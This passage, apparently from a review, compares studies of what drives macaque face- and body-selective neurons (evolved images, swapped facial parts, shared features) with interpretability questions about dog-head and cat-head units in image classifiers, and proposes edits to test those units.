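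Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, looked for images that would activate face neurons strongly without looking like faces. They used XDream, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts images to increase a neuron's measured response. They left out the posterior patch because its neurons were already known to respond to single eyes. The remaining face neurons responded at least about three times as strongly to faces as to other objects, and the final images from XDream activated them as strongly as faces did.

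People then judged whether the images showed faces and rated how face-like they were:

| Images | Answers that there was a face | Average rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Face photographs redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Images evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

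The redrawn photographs are an important control because they show that the generator can draw recognisable faces, so its style doesn't fully explain the low scores of the evolved images. The experiment is good evidence that these neurons can fire strongly without a recognisable face. Bardon and colleagues acknowledge that monkeys might see the images differently from the people who judged them. The images also don't show which of their features the neurons needed.

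Results from the posterior patch seem to suggest that neurons respond to parts at an early stage and to whole faces later. Earlier studies fit this pattern, having found that neurons in the middle face patches respond to the details of facial features, their arrangement and whether the face is upside down. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) expected neurons in the anterior patches, which come later still, to depend even more on combinations of features.

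To test this, they divided photographs of ten monkeys into parts and recombined them into realistic images. One set of 100 images paired every monkey's eyes with every monkey's mouth. Other sets exchanged the inner and outer face, the head and body, or the monkey and the background. There were 1,350 images in total, including parts shown alone and images at several sizes. They recorded each neuron's responses to at least ten presentations of each image.

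Of 208 face-selective neurons, 48 responded mainly to differences in the eyes, 23 to differences in the mouth and 64 to differences in the outer face. For one neuron, the choice of eyes explained 38 per cent of the variation in its responses, the choice of mouth 2 per cent, and the interaction between them at most 2 per cent. Many neurons that responded more strongly to particular eyes still did so when the researchers put those eyes into an image of a different monkey and scene, even when the eyes made up only 0.3 per cent of the image.

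This is direct evidence of a cause, because the researchers changed the eyes and kept the rest of the image the same. But the main experiment swapped one monkey's eyes for another's, so it did not test whether the neurons needed eyes to fire. A neuron that fired equally for any monkey's eyes, and only when eyes were present, would show no effect. Waidmann and colleagues also showed parts on their own. As a group, the 48 eye neurons responded about as strongly to isolated eyes as to eyes within larger images, so the eye region seems to be enough to make them fire. That region included the eyebrows, forehead and nearby skin, so it could be divided further.

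The results also show that a neuron's late position in a visual system isn't evidence that it needs a whole face to fire. By the same reasoning, a dog unit's late position in a classifier doesn't show that it needs a whole head.

Body-selective neurons raise the same question. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues recorded from body-selective areas in macaques and used an image classifier to model the responses. Models fitted only to responses to pictures of monkeys' bodies also partly predicted responses to objects, which suggests that some of the same features drive both. They then used gradients to highlight the features an object shared with a similar body image. Many of the highlighted object parts resembled parts of a monkey's body.

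These highlights are attributions in a model of the neurons, so they suggest what to test in the real ones. If a highlighted handle looks like a monkey's arm, for example, a researcher could remove the handle and record the response again. Lappe and colleagues also describe earlier work in which face neurons still responded to face-like objects after scrambling had destroyed their resemblance to faces.

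### What is known about particular units

In 2025, Han and colleagues described a sparse autoencoder unit for roaring faces that needed eyes and a nose together to fire. Unit 143 in InceptionV1 can fire strongly on optimised images without eyes, so eyes aren't necessary for every unit that seems to respond to dogs' heads. Neither result settles Olah's question about unit 409, which may respond to heads, snouts or fur.

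For several of the units and groups of units described here, the studies identify possible causes but don't report the edits that could separate them:

| Units | Evidence reported | Edits that would help |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet channels that match cats' heads | Position of the strongest responses | Remove the eyes but keep the head, then do the reverse |
| AlexNet's wheel, leg and paw channel | Labels for its strongest responses to three classes | Move the part away from the ground |
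| AlexNet's channel 183 | Optimised images, the top photograph and class averages | Change the dog's colour and shine, then hide its eyes or head |
| InceptionV1's dog-head units | Weights from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues | Remove each feature from heads facing left and right |

The method Waidmann and colleagues used on monkeys could also work well for the dog-head units. Besides removing the eyes and showing them alone, a researcher could swap eyes between photographs of dogs to test whether the kind of eyes matters.
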